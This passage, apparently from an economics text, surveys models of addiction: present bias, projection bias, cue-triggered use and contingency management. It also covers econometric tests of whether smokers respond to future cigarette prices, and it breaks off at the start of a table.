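This helps explain why one drink can end months of sobriety. According to Dong, a consistent person in Becker and Murphy's model who finds abstinence best will generally return to it after a small lapse. Dong also finds that an unexpected shock can push people past a limit set at moderate use, but that a limit set at abstinence doesn't have this weakness. This may be why more than 90 percent of American treatment programs promote abstinence.

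### The cost of putting off quitting

Becker and Murphy argued that people who start drinking after a divorce or a death would be even unhappier without alcohol. O'Donoghue and Rabin test this idea in their model. Suppose that after a bereavement, one year without alcohol lowers a person's well-being by 10 units, drinking has no other appeal, and a year of abstinence clears the stock. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, the greatest possible loss under their formulas is 10 units for a consistent person, 12.5 for a sophisticated one, and 60 for a naive one. Most of the naive person's loss comes from putting off quitting year after year, long after the grief has passed. In this model, Becker and Murphy's defense holds for consistent people but can fail badly for naive ones.

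Trying to quit can also do harm. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, temptation alternates between very high and very low. The naive person smokes in every high period and quits in every low one, going through withdrawal each time. The sophisticated person gives up trying and smokes throughout. Compared with never smoking, the sophisticated person loses about 28 units and the naive person about 47, even though the naive person smokes half as often.

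O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of them. Gruber and Köszegi cite some evidence of such unawareness from a survey of high school seniors who smoked. In the survey, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those smoking more than a pack a day, the seniors who expected to quit were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74 percent) as those who expected to continue (72 percent).

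These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a consistent plan based on accurate expectations. But they don't prove present bias, because teenagers who underestimated how strong their cravings would become would make the same mistake. And Piccoli and Tiezzi devised a test to tell consistent smokers from naive ones, but could not reject consistency among Russian smokers.

### Paying for restraint

Present bias also explains the demand for commitment devices. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish these from quitting aids such as nicotine gum, which make abstaining less painful. A consistent person might buy the gum, but has no use for a device that only makes smoking less attractive, because they could just choose not to smoke. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. The sophisticated smoker in the constant-temptation example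 would give up as much as 4.15 units today for a guarantee of lifelong abstinence. The naive person would give up nothing, because they already expect to abstain.

Neither model includes cues. In both, two smokers of the same age with the same stock and tastes face the same temptation, even if one is in a bar and the other in a library. The models also don't allow a person to recognize a choice as a mistake while making it. A present-biased smoker may wish beforehand not to smoke and regret it afterwards, but they prefer to smoke when they light the cigarette.

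But cues probably can't fully replace present bias. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) describes people who prefer $50 now to $100 in three years, but do not prefer $50 in six years to $100 in nine. The pattern persists when both payments are delayed by another month, so excitement about money in hand is unlikely to be the cause. If "now" means less than a month, β cannot explain the reversal because it applies equally to both delayed payments, but a hyperbolic discount curve can.

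O'Donoghue and Rabin also assume that people correctly predict how using a drug today will change their later cravings. Even the naive smoker in their model, who wrongly expects to quit tomorrow, correctly predicts how painful withdrawal will be.

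## Mispredicted craving and failed attempts to quit

A smoker with no present bias can still fail to quit if they misjudge how a craving will feel. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They call this error *projection bias*.

### A forecast pulled toward the present

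Suppose that a person's well-being depends on what they do, c, and on a state, s, such as the addictive stock or the strength of a craving. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict how c will feel in state s arrives at:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

The person's prediction is a weighted average of the true future utility and the utility the same act would bring in their present state. The weight on the present state, α (alpha), ranges from 0, where the prediction is correct, to 1, where the person expects their tastes to stay exactly as they are. The person foresees the future state itself correctly, so a new smoker may know that a year of smoking will leave them hooked and still underestimate what being hooked is like.

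In the earlier example of the addiction trap, smoking was worth 5 units to a newcomer and abstaining was worth 0. For someone with a stock of 4, the values were 1 and −12. A newcomer with an α of 0.5 who imagines having that stock expects values of 3 and −6. This newcomer underestimates how bad they will feel whether they smoke or abstain. They also underestimate how much better smoking will be than abstaining, expecting a gap of 9 units when the true gap will be 13. Loewenstein and colleagues consider underestimating this gap especially harmful, because people may start using a drug planning to stop, but not carry out the plan.

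### Relapsing by mistake and failing to try

In a hypothetical example, a friend at a party offers a cigarette to a former smoker who no longer has cravings. Smoking it would give 6 units of pleasure but bring the cravings back, and abstaining the next day would then cause 10 units of discomfort. Staying off cigarettes for good is worth 8 units, later smoking is worth 0, and the person does not discount the future.

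Refusing is worth 8. Smoking tonight and quitting tomorrow is worth 6 − 10 + 8 = 4, and smoking tonight and carrying on is worth 6. Someone who predicted the craving correctly would refuse. But abstaining causes this person no discomfort now, so with an α of 0.5 they expect tomorrow's discomfort to be only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Smoking tonight and quitting tomorrow then seems worth 6 − 5 + 8 = 9, so they smoke. The next day, abstaining brings 10 units of discomfort and a gain of only 8, so they smoke again and end up with 6 units instead of 8.

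The same formula can also explain why a person never tries to quit. Suppose a smoker who is craving a cigarette considers the next ten months. Each month without cigarettes would bring 5 units of benefit. Abstaining would cause 10 units of discomfort in the first month and only 1 unit in each of the other nine, once the cravings had faded. Quitting is therefore worth (5 − 10) + 9 × (5 − 1) = +31. With an α of 0.5, the smoker expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 units of discomfort in each later month, so quitting seems to be worth −5 + 9 × (5 − 5.5) = −9.5. The smoker doesn't try, and never learns how much easier abstaining would have become. To an observer, the smoker seems to have considered quitting and decided against it.

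Because cravings rise and fall, one person can make both mistakes. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that addicts make painful attempts to quit when their craving is unusually low, fail when it returns to normal, and see no point in trying when it is unusually high.

Projection bias and naive present bias can both make a person abandon a plan, but for different reasons. A present-biased person's preferences conflict over time, and the person may know it, whereas a projection-biased person has consistent preferences but a false belief about future feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore assume that the person doesn't notice the error while making it, though they allow that someone might know about the general tendency, like a shopper who avoids the supermarket when hungry.

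### Experiments on craving

Hunger is a useful test case because everyone has long experience of it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The researchers varied both how hungry the workers were when they chose and how hungry they could expect to be when the snack arrived.

| When choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
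|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers who were full but expected to be hungry chose unhealthy snacks more often than those who expected to stay full, but less often than those who were already hungry, so they had predicted only part of the change in their tastes. Hungry workers who expected to be full overestimated how much they would want unhealthy snacks then.

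Badger, Bickel and colleagues (2007) ran a similar experiment on drug craving, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. For eight weeks they studied 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine as a substitute. The participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose, either of which they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they chose just before taking a dose, while they were craving, and $35 when they chose just after.

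The participants valued the same dose on the same future day, so the difference came from their state when they chose. A change in impatience can't easily explain it, because the cash and the dose would arrive together. This timing matters because withdrawal may also affect impatience. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes another experiment in which 13 opioid patients discounted future money and heroin more steeply during withdrawal than two hours after a dose.

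The two prices give a rough idea of α. If $60 is the correct value and an extra dose would be worth nothing to someone without a craving, α is 25/60, or about 0.42. If the dose would be worth something to that person, α is higher. The study had just 13 participants, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Participants who were craving also chose between cash and an immediate extra dose, which they valued at $75. Projection bias doesn't explain why this is more than the $60 they gave for a later dose, since a craving person who predicts an equally strong craving later should be correct. Present bias could explain it, because a dose brings relief at once while cash pays for things later. A β of 0.8 would raise the price from $60 to $75.

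A newer study, *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, is evidence against another possibility, that people who are craving simply care less about money. It measured what people with opioid use disorder would pay for various goods shortly after taking their medication and about 24 hours later. When their craving was stronger, they would pay more for foods and other items related to their drug use, but not for unrelated items they found equally desirable.

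In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Michael Sayette, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) tested smokers' forecasts of craving by assigning 98 smokers to three groups. The participants smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting (Yong 2008, *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*). The "hot" group went 12 hours without smoking before the first session, which the researchers checked with a breath test, and then lit a cigarette and held it without smoking it. The "cold" group smoked right up to the session and held a roll of tape. A comparison group attended only the second session.

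At the first session, both groups named the smallest payment they would accept for delaying a cigarette by five minutes at the second session. Everyone would by then have gone 12 hours without smoking and would be holding a lit cigarette. At the second session, they could revise the price. Nearly half of the cold group asked for more money than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of the hot group, according to *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release on the study. On average, the cold group raised its price significantly, while the hot group lowered its price slightly.

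The hot group's prices also help to rule out naive present bias. The delay was in the future at the first session and immediate at the second, so naive present bias would have raised prices in both groups. A naive smoker with a β of 0.7 who asked for $7 in advance would want $10 when the time came, however strong their craving had been at the first session. But the hot group had also recently practiced holding a lit cigarette after a long abstinence, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of present craving from the effect of experience. A five-minute delay is also weak evidence of how badly a smoker would misjudge a month without smoking.

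Some evidence suggests that people make the opposite error while craving. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022), a study of nicotine dependence, cites a finding that smokers who are craving overestimate how much they will want cigarettes in the future.

### How often smokers try and succeed

According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026), 55 percent of American adults who smoked tried to quit in the year before a 2024 survey, and about 11 percent succeeded. The society counts stopping for more than a day as an attempt and stopping for at least six months as a success. The latest national figure for the share who wanted to quit is 67.7 percent, which VanFrank and colleagues reported for 2022.

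These numbers have changed little in a decade. In 2015, according to *Quitting Smoking Among Adults*, 68.0 percent of smokers wanted to stop, 55.4 percent had tried in the past year and 7.4 percent had recently quit. The comparison is approximate because the survey was redesigned in 2019.

The 2024 figures imply that about one in five people who tried to quit had succeeded. Not all of the rest had failed, because someone who quit three months before the survey and was still abstaining counts as having tried but not yet succeeded.

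Success also depends on more than the wish to quit. In VanFrank and colleagues' data, 64.3 percent of smokers without a high school diploma wanted to quit, compared with 67.8 percent of those with a graduate degree. But only 4.0 percent of the first group had recently succeeded, compared with 16.8 percent of the second. An observer who judged how much people valued quitting by whether they had succeeded would infer a large difference between the groups, even though they reported wanting to quit at similar rates.

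In older data on young smokers, the lightest smokers misjudged their future the most. Loewenstein and colleagues cite figures that the US government published in 1994. Among high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were, and 28 percent were smoking daily. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68 percent expected to be smoking in five years, and 80 percent were smoking at least half a pack a day by then. (The figures that Gruber and Köszegi cite for heavy smokers are somewhat lower.)

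Projection bias predicts the occasional smokers' large error, since they had not yet felt a strong craving. The heavy smokers' error is harder to explain this way because they knew the craving well. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these students may have answered soon after a cigarette, but concede that overconfidence about self-control may have affected both groups.

### Why an attempt fails

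Suppose a smoker throws away a pack on Sunday and buys another on Wednesday. Naive present bias could explain this if quitting looked worthwhile only until the discomfort was immediate. Judged by the smoker's long-run preferences, trying to quit was then right and abandoning the attempt was the mistake. It would support this explanation if the smoker's forecast about quitting was just as optimistic when made during a craving, or if the payment they required to abstain rose as the day arrived even though the craving had not changed.

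If the cause was projection bias, the smoker should be confident when forecasting after a cigarette and doubtful when forecasting before one, even about the same Wednesday. Trying to quit may then have been the mistake, because a smoker who had known how bad Wednesday would feel might have decided that quitting was not worth it. But the smoker may also have made the opposite error on Wednesday, giving up because they expected the craving to last much longer than it would.

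Researchers who look for projection bias in smokers' forecasts also have to measure present bias, because smokers who are naive about their own present bias make overly optimistic forecasts too. Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, tested for both biases in a field experiment and found that a simple model of projection bias did not fit their data.

A third possibility is that the smoker met a cue on Wednesday, such as a friend lighting up, and smoked without wanting to. If so, the smoker valued quitting just as much on Wednesday as on Sunday, and relapses should cluster around cues, even among people with the same stock and the same general level of craving. In the strict version of Bernheim and Rangel's model, once the hot mode has begun, a larger reward for abstaining would not prevent the lapse, though it might persuade the smoker to avoid the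 friend beforehand. The smokers in Sayette and colleagues' experiment do not fit this version, because they held a lit cigarette during a craving and still named a price for waiting, although that may be easier to do in a laboratory than in a bar.

Finally, the attempt may have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose a smoker has a 20 percent chance of quitting, and that trying lowers their welfare by 10 units while success raises it by 100. The expected net gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units, so trying makes sense even though four in five such attempts will fail.

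A smoker who is still learning how hard quitting is would become less hopeful with each failure. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success and that no attempt will ever work. Their estimated chance of success is 20 percent for the first attempt, 15 percent for the second, 10.6 percent for the third and 7.1 percent for the fourth. Only the first three attempts are worth making. A smoker who tries a new method each time has more reason to stay hopeful.

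The National Cancer Institute says that most smokers need many attempts before they quit for good. Those attempts could be reasonable gambles at poor odds. But people making such gambles should be right about the odds on average, so about a fifth of those who give themselves a 20 percent chance should succeed. They should also become less confident after each failure. The forecasts collected so far don't fit this pattern. The high school students were too optimistic, and the adult smokers whom Chaloupka and colleagues studied overestimated their chance of abstaining by nearly 40 percentage points.

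## Cue-triggered use as a mistake

In models of present bias or projection bias, smokers do what seems best to them when they light a cigarette. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, people can use a drug against their own preferences, but they know this and plan for it.

### Parties, quiet evenings and clinics

The model replaces the addictive stock with numbered *addictive states*. State 0 is for people who have never used the drug. Each period of use moves a person up one state until they reach the highest, and each period without use moves them down one, though never back to 0.

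Each period begins in the cold mode, when the person chooses one of three activities. *Exposure*, such as going to a party where the drug is easy to get, is the most enjoyable and the most dangerous. *Avoidance*, such as spending an evening at home or going to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, is less fun but brings fewer cues. *Rehabilitation*, a stay in a clinic, is less pleasant still and may cost money, but it makes drug use impossible for that period.

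Cues then arrive at random and may set off the hot mode. The hot mode is more likely after exposure than after avoidance, and generally more likely as the person moves up the ladder. A person in the hot mode always uses the drug if it is available, while a person in the cold mode takes into account the chance of entering the hot mode later.

Someone who intends to use has no reason to avoid cues, so four plans remain. Let u be the well-being of a person who goes out and does not use, and b the immediate pleasure of using. V₋ and V₊ are the values of starting the next period one state lower and one state higher. The chance of a hot mode is p after exposure and q after avoidance. Avoidance costs g in lost enjoyment, and rehabilitation costs r. In slightly simplified form, the plans are worth:

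Use: u + b + δV₊

Go out and try to abstain: u + pb + δ[(1 − p)V₋ + pV₊]

Avoid cues and try to abstain: u − g + qb + δ[(1 − q)V₋ + qV₊]

Enter rehabilitation: u − r + δV₋

Bernheim and Rangel use the term *half-hearted abstention* for going out and trying to abstain. The value of a state is the value of the best plan in it. Each state's value depends on the values of neighboring states, so the equations have to be solved together.

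The comparison becomes simpler with one more number, the net harm of using once:

N = δ(V₋ − V₊) − b

Compared with going out and being certain to abstain, using lowers the person's payoff by N, half-hearted abstention by pN, avoidance by g + qN, and rehabilitation by r. The person picks the plan with the smallest loss.

### A solved example

Suppose there are four states above 0. Using always brings 10 units of pleasure, avoidance costs 3, rehabilitation costs 12, and δ is 0.9. A person who abstains in state 1 stays there, as does a person who uses in state 4. The other numbers, again invented, are:

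| State | Well-being without use (u) | Chance of hot mode if exposed (p) | Chance if avoiding cues (q) | Value of the state (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 70 |
| 4 | −11 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 |

The last column is the solution. In state 2, for example, the net harm of using is 0.9 × (100 − 70) − 10 = 17. The costs of the four plans in each state are then:

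| State | Use | Half-hearted abstention | Avoidance | Rehabilitation | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 2.95 | 12 | use |
| 2 | 17 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 12 | half-hearted abstention |
| 3 | 35 | 17.5 | 10 | 12 | avoidance |
| 4 | 17 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 12 | rehabilitation |

In state 1, using is worth its later harm. In state 2 it no longer is, but the risk of a lapse is too small to justify staying home. In state 3 a lapse would be so harmful that the person avoids cues. In state 4 a lapse does less harm because there is no worse state to enter, but cues are now so powerful that avoiding them helps little, so the person pays for a clinic.

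This person never stays in one state. After rehabilitation they return to state 3, avoid cues and usually improve. Then they stop avoiding cues, go out, and eventually use again on purpose. In the long run they use in half of all periods, and about 24 percent of that use happens in the hot mode, against their wishes. If cues had no effect, they would alternate between states 1 and 2, and the value of state 1 would be about 116 instead of 100.

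Fear of cues can also keep people from starting. Suppose someone who has never used has a well-being of 12 per period. Never starting is worth 120, while trying the drug is worth 12 + 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 112, so this person doesn't try it. Without hot modes, trying it would be worth about 126, and the person would start.

In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), the working paper that preceded their published article, Bernheim and Rangel obtain other patterns by changing how quickly harm accumulates. Heavy users with little left to lose may give up trying to abstain. Bernheim and Rangel call this *resignation* and compare it to the lives of some long-term crack and heroin users. Others may enter a clinic intending to use again, because a break restores the high.

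The pleasure of using is the same in every state of the example, so this person becomes addicted without any reinforcement. Bernheim and Rangel see this as an advantage, because many drugs become less pleasurable with long use. They argue that rival theories can't explain why people then keep using, since those theories assume that past use makes present use more desirable. That goes too far, since smoking also becomes less enjoyable in O'Donoghue and Rabin's trap of addiction, and the smoker carries on because abstaining has become even worse.

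### What goes wrong in the hot mode

The two versions of the theory share most of their mathematics but explain the mistake differently. In the working paper, a cue narrows attention, so the person overlooks options or consequences. In the published version, drugs distort the brain's forecasts of how pleasurable use will be, and deliberate reasoning sometimes fails to override the resulting impulse.

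The working paper supports its account with Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one piece of candy immediately or two if they waited for the experimenter to return. They waited longer when the candy was covered or they had a toy to distract them. By about age five, children preferred to have the candy hidden and could explain why.

In the working paper, Bernheim and Rangel also cite an addict who rushed across town to find heroin while knowing that it would be disastrous. Inattention explains this case poorly, because the addict had not overlooked the consequences. An impulse strong enough to defeat a correct judgment fits better. They suggest that people recognize the mistake during use because the hot mode ends as soon as they have taken the drug, but that does not explain why this addict recognized it before taking any.

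The versions also differ on whether subsidizing rehabilitation can help. In the working paper it never does, because people choose rehabilitation in the cold mode, when they make no mistakes. In the published version a small subsidy helps, because taxes and transfers are pooled among people of the same age rather than the same addictive state, so the subsidy can insure people against an unlucky run of cues.

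### Mistake or change of taste

A cue may instead make smoking more worthwhile. *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) starts from experiments in which people or animals repeatedly encounter a cue together with a good, until the cue raises the extra pleasure of consuming the good. In Laibson's model, people respond rationally to these changing tastes. They also manage their exposure to cues, sometimes giving something up to do so, and may commit themselves in advance.

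For the smoker from the first section, abstaining causes 10 units of discomfort today and brings 12 units of benefit later, so without a cue the smoker abstains and gains 2. Now a friend lights up in a bar. If this cue changes the smoker's tastes, it might raise the discomfort of abstaining to 14. Abstaining is then worth −2, and smoking is the right choice. If the cue instead causes a mistake, abstaining is still worth +2, but the smoker smokes anyway.

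An observer sees the person smoke in both cases, and can't tell the cases apart by watching the smoker avoid the bar. If smoking is equally pleasant with or without the cue, both smokers lose 2 units by going to the bar, so both would give up to 2 units to stay away. Even Mischel's experiments are ambiguous, since seeing the candy might distract children from the larger prize or make them want the smaller one more.

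Commitment devices look more informative. Suppose the smoker will be in the bar regardless but can arrange in advance that nobody there will give them a cigarette. The mistaken smoker would pay up to 2 units for this arrangement. The smoker whose tastes change would pay to prevent it, because craving a cigarette without getting one is worse than smoking. Bernheim and Rangel point out that many addicts enter clinics because they expect cravings there and want to control their response. If their tastes had changed, those addicts should prefer a clinic that supplied the drug on request.

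But the craving may weaken when the drug is out of reach. If the discomfort of abstaining fell from 14 to 11 when the smoker knew no cigarettes were available, abstaining would again be worth +1, and the smoker with changing tastes would want the arrangement too. Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model offers another explanation. In that model, well-being depends partly on options that people have but do not choose, so removing a temptation can help even someone who would have resisted it.

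More detailed data about cues would solve only part of the problem. Pennesi (2020), in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior*, describes a choice as a compromise between a cold self with utility u and a hot self with utility v:

u_θ = (1 − φ(θ))u + φ(θ)v

Here θ (theta) is the intensity of the cue, and φ (phi) is the resulting weight on the hot self, which ranges from 0 with no cue to 1 at full intensity. Suppose the cold self values an ordinary caffeinated drink at 0.5 and a new energy drink at 0, while the hot self values them at 0.5 and 1. The person buys the ordinary drink when φ is below 0.5 and the energy drink when it is above. An observer who saw both purchases but ignored the shop's advertisements, which act as the cue, might conclude that the person was indifferent between the drinks.

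A researcher can work out both sets of preferences by varying a cue's intensity. When φ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the model resembles a single period of Bernheim and Rangel's. Pennesi leaves open whether to judge welfare by the cold self's utility or by the combination. A researcher can observe what the person chooses under each cue, but needs a further argument to decide which choices are mistakes.

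### Wanting and liking

Bernheim and Rangel base that argument on research into the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system, which nearly all addictive drugs stimulate. In the 1950s, Olds and Milner found that rats would press a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate this system electrically, ignoring food, water and mates. Researchers inferred that dopamine produces pleasure and that addicts use drugs for that pleasure.

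Later experiments undermined that view. Dopamine cells respond to an unexpected reward, but once an animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead. This pattern suggests a learning signal that tracks the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. Bernheim and Rangel also report that unpleasant and merely novel events can release dopamine, and that addicts' dopamine systems stay active long after a high has passed.

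Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguished *wanting* from *liking*. They use *liking* for the pleasure of a reward and *wanting* for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, which they also call *incentive salience*. Rats that can barely transmit dopamine still like food, since they react normally to sweet and bitter tastes, but rats on dopamine-blocking drugs eventually stop seeking and eating it. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use sensitizes the system behind wanting without increasing liking.

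If they are right, an addict may pursue a drug far more intensely than its pleasure warrants. Bernheim and Rangel's argument requires such a gap between what people do and what is good for them. The learning and wanting accounts explain the gap differently, however. A faulty learning signal could make addicts overestimate the pleasure, while excessive wanting could drive even someone who forecasts it correctly, like the addict who knew that finding heroin would be disastrous.

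Robinson and Berridge restated and defended their theory in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025). Critics doubt that the animal findings carry over to people. Bernheim and Rangel mention brain scans in which long-term methamphetamine users had fewer dopamine receptors than non-users, which doesn't obviously suggest a more sensitive system. But the scans don't show whether the difference came before the drug use. Defenders reply that sensitization may appear only around drug cues, which a scanner room lacks.

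Even if wanting and liking separate in people, that alone doesn't show that cue-triggered use is a mistake. People value things other than pleasure, so acting without much liking isn't always acting against one's preferences. Relieving an unpleasant craving is also a real benefit. Bernheim and Rangel leave this benefit out by assuming that the hot mode does not itself affect well-being, although they accept that real cues probably change tastes as well as cause mistakes.

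The argument also does not show that a strong desire is irresistible. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, accept the incentive-salience account but conclude that addictive desires resemble many of the desires of people who are not addicted. Addictive desires are stronger because of how they are acquired. On this view, addicts face an especially hard version of ordinary temptation, and the neuroscience does not imply that they will use drugs whatever the consequences.

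### Paying people to abstain

In a treatment called *contingency management*, clinics give patients vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples. Trials have found that even modest rewards reduce drug use, which is puzzling if people in the hot mode ignore consequences.

Larger incentives also seem to work. According to Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, addicted pilots and anesthesiologists are good at giving up drugs when they are tested regularly and risk losing their jobs. Avoiding cues is probably not the whole explanation, since anesthesiologists who return to work handle opioids there.

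In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman uses evidence of this kind to argue more generally that addicts' drug use is voluntary. He calls behavior voluntary if its consequences can influence it, as they can influence a wink but not a reflexive blink. He also points to national surveys in which most people who had once been addicted had stopped, usually without treatment and often for ordinary reasons such as work and family. But he thinks people choose what looks best at the moment and end up worse off overall, which puts him closer to the present-biased models than to Becker and Murphy.

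Bernheim and Rangel's strict model is consistent with some of this evidence, because people learn about the rewards in advance and can respond in the cold mode. Suppose the person in the example can earn a prize worth 2 units for one period without use. In state 1, the prize raises the net harm of using from −1 to +1, so the person tries to abstain and the chance of use falls from 100 to 10 percent. The prize doesn't affect the hot mode, but it eliminates most use because most use was deliberate.

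In state 2 the person is already trying to abstain, so the same prize has no effect. Only a prize of more than 13 units would persuade them to avoid cues, which would cut their chance of use from 20 to 10 percent. The strict model therefore implies that modest rewards work mainly on people who still intend to use. Many patients in treatment say they want to stop, yet small rewards work on them. This is evidence against the model, unless many of those patients privately plan to keep using or were already close to changing their routines.

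A more flexible version lets consequences affect the chance of entering the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel already suggest in the working paper that when people take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking alcohol physically unpleasant, anticipating the reaction makes cues less likely to trigger a craving. They also suggest that a reminder of familiar harms can prevent a lapse by redirecting attention, and a voucher might work as such a reminder. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends their model so that expected consequences strengthen the cognitive control that competes with the impulse to use, and the payoff from use declines with age, so people can recover without treatment.

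Incentives could also work during a craving. Suppose that, in Pennesi's model, the cold self values abstaining over smoking by 2 units, the hot self values smoking over abstaining by 8, and a cue gives each self half the weight. Smoking then comes out ahead by 3 units, so the person smokes. If a reward for abstaining is worth 4 units to each self, abstaining comes out ahead by 1 unit, and the person abstains. The model also fits Sayette and colleagues' smokers, who could name a price for waiting during a craving.

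Offering a reward only after a craving had begun would help distinguish these explanations. Such a reward could not influence earlier plans, so the strict model implies that it would have no effect. The usual trials cannot distinguish the explanations, because patients know the reward's terms from the start and a urine test does not show whether a patient resisted a craving or avoided one.

Bernheim and Rangel describe complete insensitivity to price in the hot mode as an extreme assumption, and they expect that relaxing it would make taxes on addictive goods more attractive. Relaxing it would also weaken the claim that hot-mode use reveals nothing about preferences. If a $5 voucher stops a person from using and a $2 voucher does not, the observer has measured the strength of the impulse. Under Laibson's theory, that strength would be part of what the drug is worth to the person at that moment,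 but Bernheim and Rangel could still attribute it to wanting without liking.

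## Tests of whether smokers respond to future prices

Becker and Murphy's model implies that smokers who expect a price rise will cut down before it happens. A *myopic* smoker, who is influenced by past use but ignores future consequences, will not cut down until the price rises. Since about 1990, economists have used this difference to test the model.

### The test equation

The usual test starts from the quadratic utility function given earlier. Suppose that each period is a year and that only last year's smoking affects this year's well-being, so Sₜ = aₜ₋₁. One more cigarette this year then brings an immediate benefit of A − Baₜ + Raₜ₋₁ and costs μpₜ in other spending. Next year it will be part of the stock, where it will make that year's cigarettes more enjoyable, adding Raₜ₊₁, and do harm of H + Kaₜ. On the best plan, the gains and losses from the last cigarette cancel out:

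A − Baₜ + Raₜ₋₁ − μpₜ + δ(Raₜ₊₁ − H − Kaₜ) = 0

Solving for this year's smoking gives the test equation:

aₜ = k + γaₜ₋₁ + δγaₜ₊₁ − ηpₜ

Here γ (gamma) is R/(B + δK), η (eta) is μ/(B + δK), and k collects the constants. Last year's smoking raises this year's by γ per cigarette. Next year's smoking has the same effect multiplied by δ, because the extra enjoyment comes a year later. Dividing the coefficient on next year's smoking by the coefficient on last year's therefore estimates the discount factor, δ. For a myopic smoker, δ is zero and next year's smoking drops out of the equation. If the stock fades more slowly, last year's and next year's prices also enter the equation, but the ratio is still δ.

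As an illustration, let γ be 0.4, and suppose that a price rise of one dollar would cut smoking by one cigarette a day if smoking in other years stayed the same. The equation then implies these changes in daily smoking after a permanent rise:

| Smoker | Year before the rise | First year of the rise | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking (δ = 0.9), warned a year ahead | −0.9 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
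| Forward-looking (δ = 0.9), not warned | 0 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Myopic (δ = 0) | 0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

Smokers who anticipate future prices and smokers who don't both respond more to a price rise in the long run than in the first year, so a response that grows over time is a sign of habit. Only a drop in smoking before the price rises suggests that smokers are looking ahead.

### Why researchers use future prices

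A researcher can't estimate the equation just by comparing each year's smoking with smoking in the years before and after. Someone with a stressful job or a spouse who smokes will smoke heavily in all three years without planning ahead. Habit also makes this year's smoking a cause of next year's. Present and future smoking would therefore be strongly correlated even if every smoker were myopic.

The standard solution is an *instrument*, something that shifts next year's smoking but has no other connection with this year's. Next year's price seems suitable because, in the simple equation, it affects this year's smoking only through next year's. Researchers use prices to predict next year's smoking, then check whether this year's smoking moves with the prediction. They use past prices in the same way for last year's smoking. This method works only if smokers have some idea of what cigarettes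 will cost next year and nothing else links future prices to present smoking.

### The first estimates

Frank Chaloupka was the first to test the model on data about individuals, in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, a working paper later published as a journal article in 1991. The data came from a US health survey from 1976 to 1980, and the main sample contained 14,305 people. Chaloupka matched them to cigarette prices in their state and within 25 miles of their county, since many smokers bought cigarettes across state borders.

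The equation requires data on three consecutive years of smoking, but the survey recorded yearly smoking only for the present and the previous year. Chaloupka therefore treated present smoking as "next year" and the previous year's as "this year". For the year before that, he used the most a person had ever regularly smoked, which could date from long before.

In the simplest version, the coefficient was 0.486 on past smoking and 0.338 on future smoking. Chaloupka concluded that smoking was addictive and that smokers were not myopic. The estimated long-run *price elasticity*, the percentage change in smoking for each 1 percent rise in price, was between −0.27 and −0.38. Estimates from the same survey that did not account for addiction had been between −0.01 and −0.07.

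Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy published the best-known test in 1994, using annual cigarette sales per person in each US state from 1955 to 1985. They too found that consumption depended on both past and future consumption. Chaloupka's paper reports long-run price elasticities of −0.51 to −0.80 from an early version of their study. In the published version, the long-run elasticity was almost twice the short-run elasticity, as the model predicts for an addictive good.

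### Implausible discount factors

The same estimates imply that smokers discount the future surprisingly heavily. The ratio of Chaloupka's coefficients on future and past consumption, 0.338/0.486, gives a discount factor of about 0.70, or an annual discount rate of 44 percent. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the state-level test with data up to 1997, the coefficient on future consumption was only about a third of the coefficient on past consumption, which implies a discount factor of about one-third. At that rate, a disease 20 years away would count for less than a billionth as much as the same disease today. A smoker who discounted the future that heavily would have had no reason to react to the Surgeon General's 1964 report, yet young men did.

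Chaloupka also estimated the equation separately by education and age. In the simplest version, the results were:

| Group | Past smoking | Future smoking | Implied discount factor |
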